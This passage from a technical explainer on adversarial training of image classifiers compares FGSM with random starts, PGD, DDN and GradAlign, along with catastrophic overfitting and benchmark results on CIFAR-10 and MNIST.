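| FGSM, with early stopping | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
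| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

An exact solver proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within ε = 0.1 for small MNIST networks trained with randomly started FGSM, compared with 96.7% for those trained with PGD. Training on a one-step attack can therefore produce real robustness.

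Wong's group suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel change in PGD training to be exactly +ε or −ε, which removes the variety inside the budget. The resulting model's accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary.

They argue that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. For a step of size α, the typical L2 length after clipping to the budget is

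√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With the recommended α = 1.25ε, a random-start perturbation is about 0.89ε√d long, 11% shorter than a plain FGSM perturbation. At ε = 8/255, this equals the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. The curvature of the loss affects a shorter step less. With early stopping, training with the plain 7/255 step gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

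This explanation also fits the limits of the random start. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 in longer runs at a fixed budget.

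Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when the input gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. This keeps the loss closer to linear, so a single-step attack remains effective.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted pattern instead of the picture. This resembles the explanation of label leaking. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies including random noise, regularisation and adaptive step sizes.

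The most detailed measurements come from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the two directions became unrelated.

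Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the loss would therefore do almost nothing to undo the change. The loss was also no lower for the collapsed network, which is evidence against the idea that the network collapses because doing so lowers the loss.

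Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. Pan added this to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

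A robustness test needs a strong enough attack. After the collapse, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%, but the model had almost no robustness left against ten-step PGD.

### Training with PGD

PGD training avoids most of these problems by solving the inner maximization more accurately. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used seven steps of two grey levels each, within a budget of eight. They used one random start per image because the image gets a new start each time it reappears in training.

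Each batch of PGD training needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while FGSM training needs two and ordinary training needs one. Wong and colleagues estimate that Mądry's full run would take about 83 hours on their graphics card. They cut PGD training to 69 minutes with a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, but FGSM training with the same improvements took 12 minutes.

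PGD training also needs a larger network than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to correctly label every image within the distortion budget of each training image, not just the training image itself, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary. When Mądry's group trained a very small MNIST network with PGD, the network gave every image the same label, although it could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training. Robustness improved as they widened the network.

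The need for larger networks may explain why Kurakin's group saw no benefit when it used examples from iterative attacks in earlier ImageNet training. The group itself suggested that the task might require much larger models.

Training on PGD examples greatly increases the L∞ distortion needed to fool a network, as BIM's results in Dong, Fu and colleagues' benchmark showed. But the protection may not extend far beyond the training budget. The accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network dropped sharply soon after the attack budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

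### Training with DDN

Rony and colleagues train on the nearest adversarial example DDN can find, instead of the highest-loss example within a set distance of the image. If the perturbation is longer than a fixed cap, they shorten it to the cap. They aim to push the decision boundary away from each training image.

In the three-pixel classifier, the decision boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.57, so DDN produces an image there, with a loss of 0.69. L2 PGD with a budget of 1 goes well past the boundary and reaches a loss of 1.35. If training moves the boundary out to 1.5 and DDN's perturbation is capped at 1, it has to be shortened to 1, and both methods train on the same image. The methods therefore differ mainly on images whose nearest adversarial example is still inside the cap.

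On CIFAR-10, Rony's group trained a network on clean images for 200 epochs, then for 30 more on DDN examples with distortion capped at 1. They ran 100 iterations of the attack for every batch, so each adversarial epoch takes much more computation than one with seven-step PGD, but the training needs fewer such epochs.

They tested the result with DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each image:

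| CIFAR-10 network | Median L2 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.12 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mądry's, trained with PGD | 0.58 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| Rony's, trained with DDN | 0.82 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

PGD training multiplied the median distortion needed by almost five, and DDN training by almost seven. The DDN-trained network also had higher clean accuracy (89.0% versus 87.3%). On MNIST, DDN training raised the median from 1.39 to 2.55. Some perturbations that fooled the MNIST network were large enough to change the digit itself, for example from a 0 to a 6.

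### Is the comparison with PGD fair?

The comparison favours DDN because Mądry's group trained their network against L∞ attacks, while Rony's group tested both networks in L2. An L2 attack can change a few pixel values by a large amount, but no value in the PGD training examples changed by more than eight grey levels.

Two linear classifiers with 100 inputs show how much the norm can matter. Suppose both give an image a score of 1:

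| Weights | L∞ distortion needed | L2 distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 weights of 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Training against L∞ attacks favours a single large weight, while training against L2 attacks favours many small ones. Each classifier therefore looks more robust when distortion is measured in the norm it was trained against.

In Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiment, described in the section on failed attacks, training with L2 PGD also made networks far more robust in L2 than training with L∞ PGD did. So some of DDN's advantage on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the choice of norm. The networks also differed slightly in design and training schedule. A fair test would train the same network with L2 PGD at a budget of 1.

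The measured robustness looks more reliable. DDN was both the training attack and one of the test attacks, which could have hidden a weakness, but accuracy at a distortion of 0.5 was almost the same under the Carlini–Wagner attack (67.9%) as under DDN (68.0%). However, all three test attacks use gradients, so their agreement does not rule out gradient masking. Rony's group came third for robust models at the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest.

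Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantee of the min-max approach, but they argue that this guarantee does not strictly hold in practice because PGD only approximates the worst case.

### Where robust accuracy stands

In Bunzel's 2026 compilation of RobustBench results, the best CIFAR-10 network keeps 75.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Mądry's network keeps about 44% under the strongest attacks described earlier, and RobustBench lists 59.5% for a well-known 2019 model. These figures can't be compared with the 67.6% for DDN training, which is for an L2 budget of 0.5.

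Better training attacks explain only part of this progress. Pan and Yao (2026) point out in *FastAT Benchmark* that leading entries use different network designs and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They warn that so much generated data can blur the distinction between training and test images and inflate the results.

Their own benchmark bans extra data and trains every method on the same small network, ResNet-18, for 100 epochs. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include:

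| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training. Plain FGSM scores well above zero because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually from before any collapse. Results with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points between runs.

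Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, the safer conclusion is that they match it. The paper says weights were averaged for every method, but it lists PGD training both with and without averaging. The averaged version is the fairer comparison for LIET, and it scores half a point higher than LIET. Testing only with ten-step PGD would have reversed that order, with LIET at 56.7% and averaged PGD training at 55.1%.

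Pan and Yao call PGD the de facto standard for adversarial training. The methods in their benchmark that need less computation mostly use modified versions of FGSM, and none trains with DDN.
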